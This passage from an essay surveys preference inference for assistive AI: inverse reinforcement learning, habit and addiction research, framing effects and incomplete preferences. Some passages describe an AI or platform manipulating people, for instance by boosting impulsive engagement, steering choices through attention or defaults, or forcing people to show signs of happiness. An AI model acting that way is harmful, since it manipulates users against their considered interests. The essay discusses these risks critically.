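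*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends these games to conversation. A language model lists a few guesses about what a user wants, scores each against the conversation, and then compares asking with acting, much as in the case of Dina's lunch. On household tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when given other users' preferences as examples. A model trained specially to ask questions satisfied 44%, and the new method asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, it asked less when users could correct its answers. Language models played the users in both tests, so real people's preferences may be harder to infer.

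The theory has advanced too. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly and have to learn each other's signals. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) identify games in which a person can reveal their goal in a single move. Suppose a builder could start a tower with either of two blocks, but only one would hint at the finished design. A builder who knows that a robot assistant is looking for hints will start with that one. Standard inverse methods can miss the hint because both blocks suit the task equally well.

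*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that an AI in an assistance game can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. This assumption did no harm in the Minecraft study, because the experimenters had assigned each participant a house. It could do harm with Mimi, who wants heroin and also wants not to want it. The AI might treat these wants as competing guesses about θ and keep looking for evidence to decide between them, although she has both.

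### The same behaviour from opposite wants

If noisy choice is too crude, perhaps an AI could learn how people go wrong at the same time as it learns what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone can't settle both. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into actions and contains all the person's skills, biases and blunders. Let π be the person's complete behaviour, meaning what they would do in every possible situation. An explanation fits if

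p(R) = π

Even an AI that knows π perfectly has one equation with two unknowns. Any reward function at all will fit, since one can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces π regardless. Three explanations in particular work for anybody:

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward |
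| Perfect minimiser | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent agent | 0 for everything | Produces π without looking at rewards |

The perfect maximiser is timtyler's construction from the discussion of utility functions for anything that acts. If Bob stops to help a stranger who has fallen over, he may love helping, he may hate it and always do what he hates most, or he may not care either way.

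Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A program that produces a fitting pair of planner and reward can also produce π with one short extra instruction, to run the planner on the reward. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. But each explanation in the table also takes only a short instruction to build from π, such as "give 1 to whatever π does", so all three are about as simple as a fitting explanation can be.

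A sensible account of a person needs more detail. For instance, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the account has to include how much more and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Flipping the signs of both the sensible reward function and its planner adds almost no complexity, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who mostly gets what they want from someone who wants the exact opposite and keeps failing.

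The argument assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the three odd ones. The point about flipped signs holds even if that conjecture is false. Without some assumption about the planner, an AI could pursue the opposite of what a person wants.

Armstrong illustrates the problem on LessWrong with an agent, H, that has two buttons, B(0) and B(1). An outside observer has a third button, X. H keeps pressing B(0) until the observer presses X, and then switches to B(1). If the observer presses X again, H switches back. After many turns it shuts off. That is H's whole program, and at least three reward functions fit it:

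- H wants to press B(0), and X overrides this, like coercive brain surgery.
- H wants to press B(1), and X frees it to do so, like a release from annoying social obligations.
- H always does what it wants, and X changes which button it enjoys.

Nothing in the program makes one of these interpretations more correct than the others. If H were a person and an AI were holding X, the choice between them would matter a great deal, because it would determine whether the same press counted as an assault, a rescue or a change of taste.

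One commenter objected that Armstrong had simplified the problem until nobody could solve it. With a living creature, the commenter argued, we could check whether pressing X makes it worse at surviving and, if so, call the press damage. Another argued that using a knife that morning to make a sandwich, rather than to stab themselves in the gut, was enough to rule out the minimiser and the indifferent agent. Armstrong replied that rejecting a few reward functions is easy, but vast numbers remain, many of them simpler than the right one. The sandwich is also evidence against the minimiser only if we assume that people mostly do what they want, and that is already an assumption about the planner.

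Observing people's brain activity might help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a woman with a strong poker hand who calls a man's bet. She may want his money, and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want him, and judge from his confidence that she will lose, which would flatter him. She calls in either case, but an observer who could see whether she was thinking about the cards or the man could tell which she wanted. The observer would need to know which brain activity represents the cards, and finding that out also takes interpretation.

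### Borrowing human assumptions

People infer what others want every day, and they often agree on the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that they didn't get from observation alone. *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* attributes this to an "empathy module" that works in much the same way in everybody. The module also leads people to make similar mistakes, such as seeing motives in the weather or the stock market.

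A commenter on that post thought an AI could borrow these assumptions without having any such module. A new factory worker who shadows a colleague can learn what it means for a machine to be "flooping" just by hearing the colleague use the word each time it happens. An AI could learn "wants to take a walk" from labelled examples in the same way, with some unclear cases at the edges. The post's author objected that goals, unlike doorknobs, are interpretations that people put on behaviour rather than things in the world. That seems true, but it doesn't count against the proposal, because the labels are human interpretations and so supply the interpretation that the behaviour alone doesn't provide.

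Language models have learned from a great deal of text in which people explain what other people want. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested how well such a model can stand in for human judgement. People agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, and with the automatic grader about an answer's quality in 41 of 57. So an AI can draw on much of this common sense, at least when it has a written statement of what the user meant, though working out what someone wants without one is harder.

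Learning what people want from their behaviour is even harder when people disagree about how to explain it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and that people's answers about their own values depended on the order of the questions. An AI that has learned from everyone's explanations may still not know whether the dieter with half a cake loves cake or wants to be thin, so its designers would have to decide whose explanation it should use.

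### Small errors in the model

Borrowed assumptions will be only roughly right, so it matters how much a small error in them can distort the inferred reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) found that one can construct tiny biases in behaviour that make the inferred reward function arbitrarily wrong. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so better models of people would steadily give better results.

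Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and Bhatia assume a single best-fitting reward function, when in most real cases there are several. In their own analysis, which allows for several, a wrong β is harmless, as it was for Omar alone, but any error in the discount rate (how much less a person values later rewards), however small, can be disastrous.

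Suppose an AI assumes that people value next year's points at 0.91 of this year's. A term that adds 910 points now and subtracts 1,000 next year is then worth 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0. The AI can add this term to a person's reward function without changing any of the behaviour it predicts, so the person's behaviour gives it no reason to leave the term out. But if the person's real figure is 0.90, the term is worth 910 − 900 = 10 to them. If both amounts are a thousand times larger, the AI still values the term at 0, but it is worth 10,000 to the person, which could outweigh everything they actually care about. Skalse and Abate prove that a similar problem arises if the AI is slightly wrong about what people's actions lead to.

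Skalse and Abate also show that tiny changes in observed behaviour can go with very different reward functions, but the difference can matter little to the person. If Omar takes soup on 51 days out of 100 and salad on the rest, the AI infers that he prefers soup. If he takes soup on 49 days, it infers that he prefers salad. Omar barely cares which he gets, but the two reward functions are complete opposites by Skalse and Abate's measure, which compares how they rank possible courses of action.

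All these results concern the worst case. An AI that considered only plausible reward functions might avoid the strange ones, as long as the true one was among those it considered. The Minecraft assistants were useful even with an imperfect model of people, but a wrong guess there meant one misplaced block, which the person could remove. An AI that acts on a wrong guess about someone's medical treatment may not get a correction in time.

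### Impulsive clicks and considered wants

Online platforms make this kind of inference all the time from what users click on and how long they stay, and they often take a longer visit as a sign of a happier user. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, though the guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

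In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item in a feed, there is a probability *q* that the considered side still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the item appeals to the impulsive side, which then moves on to the next item before the considered side can stop it. Items that the considered side wants are worth *v* on average. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time. Counting only what the considered side values, the expected utility and length of a visit are

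utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wants on reflection, and the second covers the extra ones that impulse adds. If the utility would be negative, the user decides on reflection not to visit.

Let *v* = 2 and *W* = 1. With *q* = 0.8, the user wants 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 items on average and gains 1 from each. With *p* = 0.75, impulse adds 0.75/0.25 = 3 more items, and the user loses 1 on each.

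| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive pull | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Some pull | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Strong pull | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As much pull as the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Even more pull | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| No pull, but longer-lasting interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A platform that raises *p* step by step gets longer and longer visits until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the feed with the longest visits always leaves the user with a utility of zero. A platform that raises *q* to 0.9 instead also gets visits of 10 items, but its users gain a utility of 10 from each visit. Even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness can't tell from visit length alone which of these it has done.

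Impulsive appeal can benefit the user if items with more pull are also better. Suppose *v* rises with pull, reaching 2.4 at *p* = 0.5. A visit is then worth 1.4/0.2 − 1 = 6, more than the 5 it was worth with no pull. If *v* keeps rising at the same rate, more pull eventually lowers the value of a visit, and the user quits at a *p* of about 0.9.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the considered side's preferences are the person's real ones, so they have answered Vaniver's question "which you?" before any data come in. Armstrong and Mindermann say that any inference of preferences from behavior needs an assumption of this kind. The same clicks would fit someone who truly enjoys every video and only feels guilty afterwards. A platform could learn more by asking some users whether they were glad they had visited, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give their answers relative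 to their clicks.

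## Stimulus-response models of desire

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a reward function underlies behaviour. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine that has none. It rolls forward, scans the scene with a camera, and fires a laser wherever the blue in the image passes a threshold. Anyone watching would think it was trying to rid the world of blue things. Alexander then puts it in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. A machine that wanted less blue would destroy the projector, but this one shoots at the hologram, without effect, every time it enters the room. It also does nothing to stop someone from fitting it with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, and then it shoots yellow things.

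Alexander calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". More intelligence wouldn't stop it from wasting shots on holograms. He imagines giving it a side module as clever as a human, which understands holograms but doesn't control the laser. The module might be horrified, but the program would keep firing. He says that adding exceptions for holograms and lenses to save the idea of a goal is like overfitting a curve.

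Alexander suspects that a person's "preference" only sums up separate tendencies, such as fleeing a fire and never signing up for cryonics. Someone who doesn't believe in ghosts may say so proudly among sceptics and still run from a creaking staircase at midnight. They learn both responses because saying it makes them feel clever and staying near the staircase frightens them. Alexander adds that most people want to be consistent, so they may change some of their behaviour to fit the preference they think they have. If so, an AI that tells people what preferences their behaviour reveals may change that behaviour.

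Wei Dai replied that a robot with a goal could behave the same way. Suppose it sees the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, wants fewer blue ones, and always expects its laser to change a blue cell's colour. It will shoot at the hologram forever too, because it has a goal and a false belief that it can't correct. Another commenter thought this mattered less for humans, because they can say, when asked what they want, that they aren't sure and would like to defer to a wiser version of themselves.

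### Acting to control what one perceives

Richard Kennaway, another commenter, objected that a one-way stimulus-response model leaves out half of what living things do. They act to keep what they perceive close to some target, and their actions change what they perceive next. This is the central idea of perceptual control theory, which William Powers, an engineer who had moved into psychology, developed from the 1960s on.

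Kennaway's example was a thermostat. On a workbench it looks like pure stimulus and response, because warming the sensor opens a switch and cooling the sensor closes it. In a room, the switch also controls the heating, which changes the temperature at the sensor. If somebody puts a candle beside the sensor, the heating comes on less, so the rest of the room gets colder while the sensor stays at the same temperature. An observer who didn't know about the thermostat might conclude that the candle cools the room.

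A little algebra shows why such a system can mislead an observer. Let R be the temperature on the dial, D the temperature the room would have without heating, O the number of degrees the heating adds, and P the temperature at the sensor. Then

P = D + O and O = g(R − P)

where g measures how strongly the heating reacts to a gap between dial and sensor. Solving for P gives

P = (D + gR)/(1 + g)

With R = 20 and g = 99, a cold day with D = 5 gives 14.85 degrees of heating and a room at 19.85. A mild day with D = 15 gives 4.95 degrees of heating and a room at 19.95. An observer who compares the heating with the weather will find that heating rises by about one degree for each degree the weather gets colder. That rule works until somebody turns the dial down to 17, and then its predictions are about three degrees too high. An observer who compares the heating with the temperature at the sensor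 may find no pattern, because that temperature barely moves and a little noise would hide the differences. An article in The Psychologist predicts that when people succeed in holding a perception steady, there will likewise be no reliable statistical relationship between input and output.

A stimulus-response model of desire could mislead an AI that arranges people's circumstances. Suppose Dina rings her mother whenever they haven't spoken for a week. An AI trying to get them to talk more often sets up a call on Wednesday, and Dina then skips the call she would have made on Sunday. A model that only links prompts to calls would have predicted both calls.

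Perceptual control theory is less helpful in explaining where targets come from. Alexander asked Kennaway how it would explain an animal that has never wanted heroin, gets some, and from then on prefers it to food. The theory has also remained on the margins of psychology. Alexander wrote years later, in *Book Review* (2017), that only a few people had paid attention to it. But one can accept Kennaway's objection without accepting the whole theory. The objection shows that a response model needs the person's current state and recent history as inputs, along with the stimulus.

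### Habits and plans

In the 1890s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. The cats got out faster with practice, and Thorndike concluded that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in a situation where it has had a satisfying result. He called this the law of effect. It became a foundation of behaviourism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes as aiming to promote the scientific study of behaviour. The textbook chapter *Operant Behavior* points out that a reflex makes sense in terms of the event before it, while other behaviour makes more sense in terms of what comes after it.

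An action's results can matter in two ways, however. Good results in the past may have built up a habit, or the animal may expect a good result now and act to get it. Habit learning has a simple update rule:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the value the animal has stored for an action in a given situation, r is the reward it has just received, and α sets how fast it learns. Suppose a rat starts with V = 0 for pressing a lever, each press brings food worth 1, and α = 0.2. V rises to 0.2 after one press, 0.36 after two and 0.89 after ten. If the effort of pressing counts as 0.1 on the same scale, pressing is well worth it.

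The experimenter then feeds the rat the same food away from the lever and makes the rat ill afterwards, so the food becomes worthless to it. Back at the lever, a rat that plans reasons, in effect, that pressing brings food worth 0 and takes effort worth −0.1, so it doesn't press. A rat that relies on habit still has a stored value, V, of 0.89, so it starts pressing. Experimenters withhold the food during this test because the rat could otherwise learn from each unpleasant mouthful. Each unrewarded press lowers V by a fifth, so the rat presses ten times before V falls below 0.1.

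In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran experiments of this kind and found both patterns. Rats that had pressed for food about 100 times pressed far less once the food had made them ill. In a later study by Adams, rats that had pressed 500 times kept pressing about as much as before. A single animal can therefore act as a planner at first and more like Alexander's robot after long practice.

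The evidence in humans is more mixed. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practised for three days kept pressing a button for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day's practice cut back. But Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five attempts to produce habits through extra practice had all failed. Habits show up more clearly when people have to hurry. In a 2019 study, Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people practise for days, then changed which keys they had to press. People often pressed the old key if they had to respond within a fraction of a second, but chose correctly when they had more time.

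David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, although they said they disliked it. They ate less of it in a meeting room, or when they had to eat with their non-dominant hand. This supports part of Vaniver's case, since a small change in circumstances changed what people did. But moving them to another room seems to have let them act on a taste they already had, and it's odd to say that the cinema made them want stale popcorn.

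Some researchers use this kind of learning as a model of desire. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a post about future AI systems that learn somewhat as brains do, says that a person who tries a new activity and enjoys it gains a new desire, whereas someone who learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains only a belief. The post's author has never smoked, to avoid getting addicted. People can therefore foresee how an experience would change their wants and avoid it for that reason. A model that only links situations to responses would miss this.

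### Wanting without liking

The update rule treats reward as one quantity, but the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues have found that wanting something and enjoying it depend on partly separate brain systems. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes much as human babies do, and researchers use this reaction to measure enjoyment. When Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains, the animals stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when somebody put sugar in their mouths. Mice bred to have extra dopamine worked harder for sweet food without showing more signs of enjoying it.

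Berridge and Terry Robinson think something similar happens in addiction. On their theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more and more sensitive to the drug and to anything associated with it, whether or not the person still enjoys the drug. This would explain how Mimi could crave heroin more each year while enjoying it less. If an AI measured her desire by how hard she looked for the drug, it would conclude that heroin was doing her more good than ever.

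Wanting can also change without any new experience of the thing wanted. In a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge, rats learned that a metal lever meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water in the mouth, and they shrank away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although they had never tasted the salt while craving it. Under the simple update rule, the lever's stored value would still have been negative.

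### Preferences that depend on the question

Some choices don't seem to come from a stored value. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would certainly save 200, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72% chose the first. A second group read about the same programmes described by deaths instead of lives saved. Only 22% of them chose the first programme, in which 400 people would certainly die.

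Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that the form of a question can matter as much as its wording. An AI could offer Carl two bets. The first gives him 35 chances in 36 to win $4 and otherwise costs him $1. The second gives him 11 chances in 36 to win $16 and otherwise costs him $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people pick the first bet when asked to choose, but ask for more money to give up the second. One common explanation is that the probabilities stand out when people choose and the prizes stand out when they name a price. Which bet Carl seems to prefer might therefore depend on whether the AI asks him to choose between them or to price them.

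Slovic and others concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them. This supports Vaniver's suggestion that wants arise in response to stimuli, but people don't construct all of their wants from nothing. In a 2003 study by John List, people at a sports card show received one of two items at random and could swap it for the other. Fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors swapped, while close to half of the experienced dealers did, about as many as one would expect if the item they were given didn't affect their preferences. Questions probably influence preferences most when people have little practice in choosing, as with rare medical decisions. People facing those decisions may also be the most likely to ask an AI for help.

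### Fixed payoffs and drifting attention

Decision field theory, from the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, lies between a utility model and a response model. Kaj Sotala's *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* presents it by starting from ordinary utility theory and adding one complication at a time. In his example, option A pays 200 in one event and −200 in another, while option B pays −500 and 500 respectively. The person's attention moves back and forth between the events. Thinking of the first favours A by 700, and thinking of the second favours B by 700. These impressions add up until one option is far enough ahead, and the person chooses it.

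Suppose the first event has a probability of 0.6, so that A is worth 40 on average and B is worth −100. Suppose also that the person thinks of the first event 60% of the time, and chooses once one option leads by *k* impressions. The probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 0.6ᵏ / (0.6ᵏ + 0.4ᵏ)

If a lead of one is enough, the person picks A 60% of the time. Requiring a lead of three raises this to 77%, and requiring a lead of five raises it to 88%, though the person then needs about 19 impressions on average. This would explain why the same person chooses differently on different days, and why people choose better when they take their time.

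The theory also shows how an AI could change a choice without changing what the person values. If the AI mentioned the second event so often that the person thought of it 60% of the time, the chance of choosing A when a lead of three is required would fall from 77% to 23%. If presenting B as the default gave it a head start of one impression, the chance would fall to 61%. In both cases, A would still be the better option for the person, so the AI's designers could use the payoffs to judge the result.

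That standard exists because the version of the theory Sotala describes assumes that payoffs never change. In that version, a person may neglect an outcome while choosing, but will always value it the same once it happens. Sotala thinks we know this is false. If he is right, the theory can explain a careless choice between heroin and dinner, but not how someone comes to want heroin.

### How well choices can be predicted

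An AI that arranges people's circumstances has to predict what they will do in them. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious attempt to do this across many kinds of task, a model called Centaur. Centaur is the language model Llama 3.1 with extra training on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, which include more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants.

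Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of the training and tested how well Centaur predicted their choices. They also tested it on experiments increasingly unlike those in its training data. The table shows their scores converted into the probability that each model typically gave to the choice a person made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
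|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A gambling task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems, a subject missing from the training data | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. One of its tasks was designed to distinguish habit from planning. Participants choose between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet and sometimes to the other's, and then look for treasure there. Suppose a ship makes its rare trip and the treasure is good. Someone acting on habit would take the same ship again, but a planner would take the other ship, which usually goes to that planet. Some people acted purely on habit, some purely planned, and others mixed the two. The participants that Centaur simulated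 varied in the same way. A good response model can therefore include planning, so we can predict people from their situation without assuming that they are like the blue-shooting robot.

Critics have mostly attacked the idea that Centaur explains how people think. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a model of behaviour without cognition and object that it has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the extra training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, roughly ten per choice. A better objection is that a serious theory of the mind rules some things out. Any good theory of memory rules out people remembering long lists better than short ones, but Orr and colleagues think Centaur could learn this pattern as easily as the real one. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall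 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) tested other language models on the spaceship task. These models had no special training on the task and received only information about how it works, yet they fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The paper argues that it's a fallacy to infer human-like mechanisms from a system's human-like answers.

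The mechanism matters for an AI that curates wants, though someone who only wants good predictions might not care about it. Such an AI would search through possible situations for those with the best predicted response, and it might settle on situations unlike any in its data. A model that allows people to remember 256 digits could be badly wrong about those situations. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which researchers keep refining a simple, readable model of a task until it predicts nearly as well as Centaur. They can then check whether its assumptions about people make sense.

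Predicting a particular person is harder than predicting people in general. A "digital twin" is a language model that stands in for one person, usually given a lot of information about them. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), twins made with different language models were between 55% and 69% accurate on a pricing task. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people forecast the results of five experiments, including one on whether a default makes customers choose green energy. Their forecasts were closer to how humans had behaved than to how the twins had. Ordinary people's expectations can therefore be a useful check on a twin in at least some situations.

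### Agent or device

Rather than argue about whether something has goals, one can compare how well the two kinds of model predict it. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a test that does this with probabilities. An observer considers many possible devices, which turn inputs into outputs by a fixed rule, and many possible agents, which pursue a goal given what they believe. The observer then updates on what the system does:

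odds of agent after = odds of agent before × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)

Watching Alexander's robot shoot ordinary blue objects, for however long, can't show whether it wants less blue or simply fires at blue, because both models predict the shots. Its shots at the hologram are more informative. Suppose an agent that wanted less blue and understood projectors would shoot at the hologram by mistake 10% of the time, while a device that simply fires at blue would do so 99% of the time. After three shots at the hologram, even odds become about 970 to 1 in favour of the device.

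The agent explanation, with the false beliefs Wei Dai describes, predicts those shots as well as the device explanation does. The test can still favour the device explanation, because the test gives simpler explanations more weight from the start. If describing the agent's goal and beliefs takes ten more bits than describing the rule "see blue, shoot", the agent explanation starts with odds of 1 to 1,024 relative to the device explanation. The result therefore depends on which explanations the observer considers and how they measure simplicity.

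Later work changes the system's circumstances instead of only watching it. In 2022, Zachary Kenton and colleagues defined agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. Spoiling a rat's food is roughly this kind of test, and the same rat can count as an agent after 100 presses but not after 500. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a graded measure of how much better one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given utility function.

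These tests could help an AI choose a model for each part of a person's life, for instance a habit model for what Omar does with his keys and a utility model for how he picks a flat. They don't show which goals are good for the person. If Mimi's heroin dealer leaves town, she finds another, and if the price goes up, she borrows money. By any of these tests, her pursuit of heroin would look goal-directed, while her half-hearted visits to the clinic might not.

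### What a curating AI would maximise

Suppose that the prediction problem were solved, and an AI had a perfect model of how a person responds to any situation. Vaniver's want curation then becomes a precise task. Let *x* be a situation the AI can bring about, *h* the person's history and current state, and *y* everything the person might do, feel and come to want as a result. The AI chooses the *x* that maximises

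E[M] = Σ P(y | x, h) · M(y)

where the sum runs over all the possible responses. P is the response model, which can include habits, control loops, cravings and the effects of wording. M is a measure of how good each response is, and somebody has to supply it.

For example, an AI is arranging an evening for Ravi, a widower who lives alone. It can offer him a quiz game, a phone call with his sister, or a choir rehearsal. A perfect response model gives these made-up averages:

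| Situation | Minutes he spends on it | Enjoyment that evening, out of 10 | How glad he is a month later, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz game | 150 | 6 | 3 |
| Call with his sister | 40 | 8 | 7 |
| Choir rehearsal | 100 | 5 | 9 |

An AI that maximises time spent will offer Ravi the game, one that maximises enjoyment will arrange the call, and one that maximises how glad he is later will send him to the choir. The response model supplies every number in the table but no reason to prefer one column to another. More data about Ravi would make the numbers more accurate but wouldn't help the AI choose a column.

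If M were based on the responses themselves and gave a 1 to whatever Ravi did, like timtyler's function, every evening would score the same. Basing M on measures of happiness looks more promising, but *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* warns that an AI rewarded for people's signs of happiness could increase its reward by forcing or modifying people to give more of those signs. A curating AI would be especially prone to this because it works by changing how people respond.

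The advice to want what you have suggests another measure, the share of a person's wants that are fulfilled. If Ravi has ten wants and seven of them are met, he scores 70%. If the AI gets him to want only tea and a warm room, and he has both, he scores 100%, though few people would call that an improvement. Vaniver could reply that good curation means giving people wants that are both better and easier to fulfil, but then M has to include a view about which wants are better. Skinner, who imagined a community built on reinforcement, needed such a view too, since someone had to decide which behaviour to reinforce.

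A designer might sensibly let Ravi pick the column. But that gives his judgement about his own life an authority that his clicks don't have, and the response model can't justify the difference. His answer is another response to a situation, so the AI could predict which way of asking would lead him to choose "time spent", and a designer who wanted that answer could have the AI ask that way.

Because the AI ranks uncertain situations by their average M, M is a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Under Vaniver's proposal, an AI may not need to find a utility function in each person's head. But an AI that carries out the proposal by maximising still needs a utility function of its own, and its designers have to either write that function or decide whose judgement it should follow.

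## Helping people without a complete utility function

In 2011, Freeman asked for better alternatives to modelling each person as having a utility function. Vaniver's stimulus-response model was one candidate, but an AI that uses it still needs something to maximise. Other proposals assume that people want some things more than others, but not that they can rank every outcome.

### Leaving gaps in the ranking

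Suppose Ruth can train as a nurse or as a violin maker. She has thought about it for months and prefers neither. Then the nursing school offers her a £500 grant. She would rather be a nurse with the grant than without it, but she still doesn't prefer nursing to making violins.

No utility function fits these answers. If one career had a higher number than the other, she would prefer it. If both had the same number, nursing with the £500 grant would have a higher number than violin making, and she would prefer it. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equal. Ruth's preferences are incomplete, so they break the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions.

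An AI can represent Ruth's preferences by using several utility functions at once. Suppose it scores each career out of 10 for how useful it is to other people and how absorbing the work is. Nursing gets 8 and 4, violin making gets 4 and 8, and an office job gets 5 and 5. Ruth thinks usefulness should have between 40% and 60% of the weight, but can't be more exact. The grant adds 0.2 to the total.

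| Option | Total if usefulness has 40% of the weight | Total if it has 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Nursing with the grant | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Violin making | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Office job | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The AI treats one option as better than another only if the first scores higher at every weight Ruth accepts. It can therefore rule out the office job and help her apply for the grant, but it leaves the choice between nursing and violins to her. If the grant were worth more than four times as much to her, it would settle that choice too.

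This works only if the AI knows which weights Ruth accepts. Engineers often use a simpler method, Pareto optimisation, which discards an option only if another is at least as good on every count and better on one. That method would keep the office job, which is more absorbing than nursing and more useful than violin making. In Wang's more extreme example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake are both Pareto optimal, because eating the cake is better on one count, getting cake. Wang doubts that any later optimisation step can distinguish a hard choice from a tie. Using a range of weights does seem to distinguish them in Ruth's case, but only because she could say where the range ends.

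The usual way of collecting preferences hides such gaps. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that developers usually train language models on people's choices between two answers, without letting anyone say that they can't compare them. If Ruth has to name a career each time, she may say nursing on Monday and violins on Tuesday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone like Ruth will look irrational to the AI. An AI using the noisy-choice formula would infer from an even split that the careers are tied, and then send her to nursing school for the sake of £500. Letting her answer "I can't say" would avoid this mistake.

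Ruth is probably not unusual. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

Perhaps Ruth has a complete ranking but doesn't know what it is. A small grant wouldn't remove that uncertainty either, so her answers fit both explanations. Wang thinks some choices would stay hard even with perfect information, and uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student torn between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The student could know exactly what each choice would achieve and still not know how to weigh the two. *The Specification Trap* draws a similar conclusion from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. An AI can help Ruth without settling this debate. It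 could arrange for her to spend a week in a hospital and a week in a workshop, and see whether she still hesitates.

The standard argument against incomplete preferences is that people who have them can accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose Ruth has a nursing place with a £500 grant. She swaps it for a violin apprenticeship because she has no preference between them, and later swaps the apprenticeship for a nursing place without the grant. She didn't mind either swap, but she has lost £500. She can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up, so an AI that trades for her has to keep a record of those options. After the first swap, she would act as if she preferred the apprenticeship to nursing without the grant, so her own choice, not the AI's, would fill part of the gap in her preferences.

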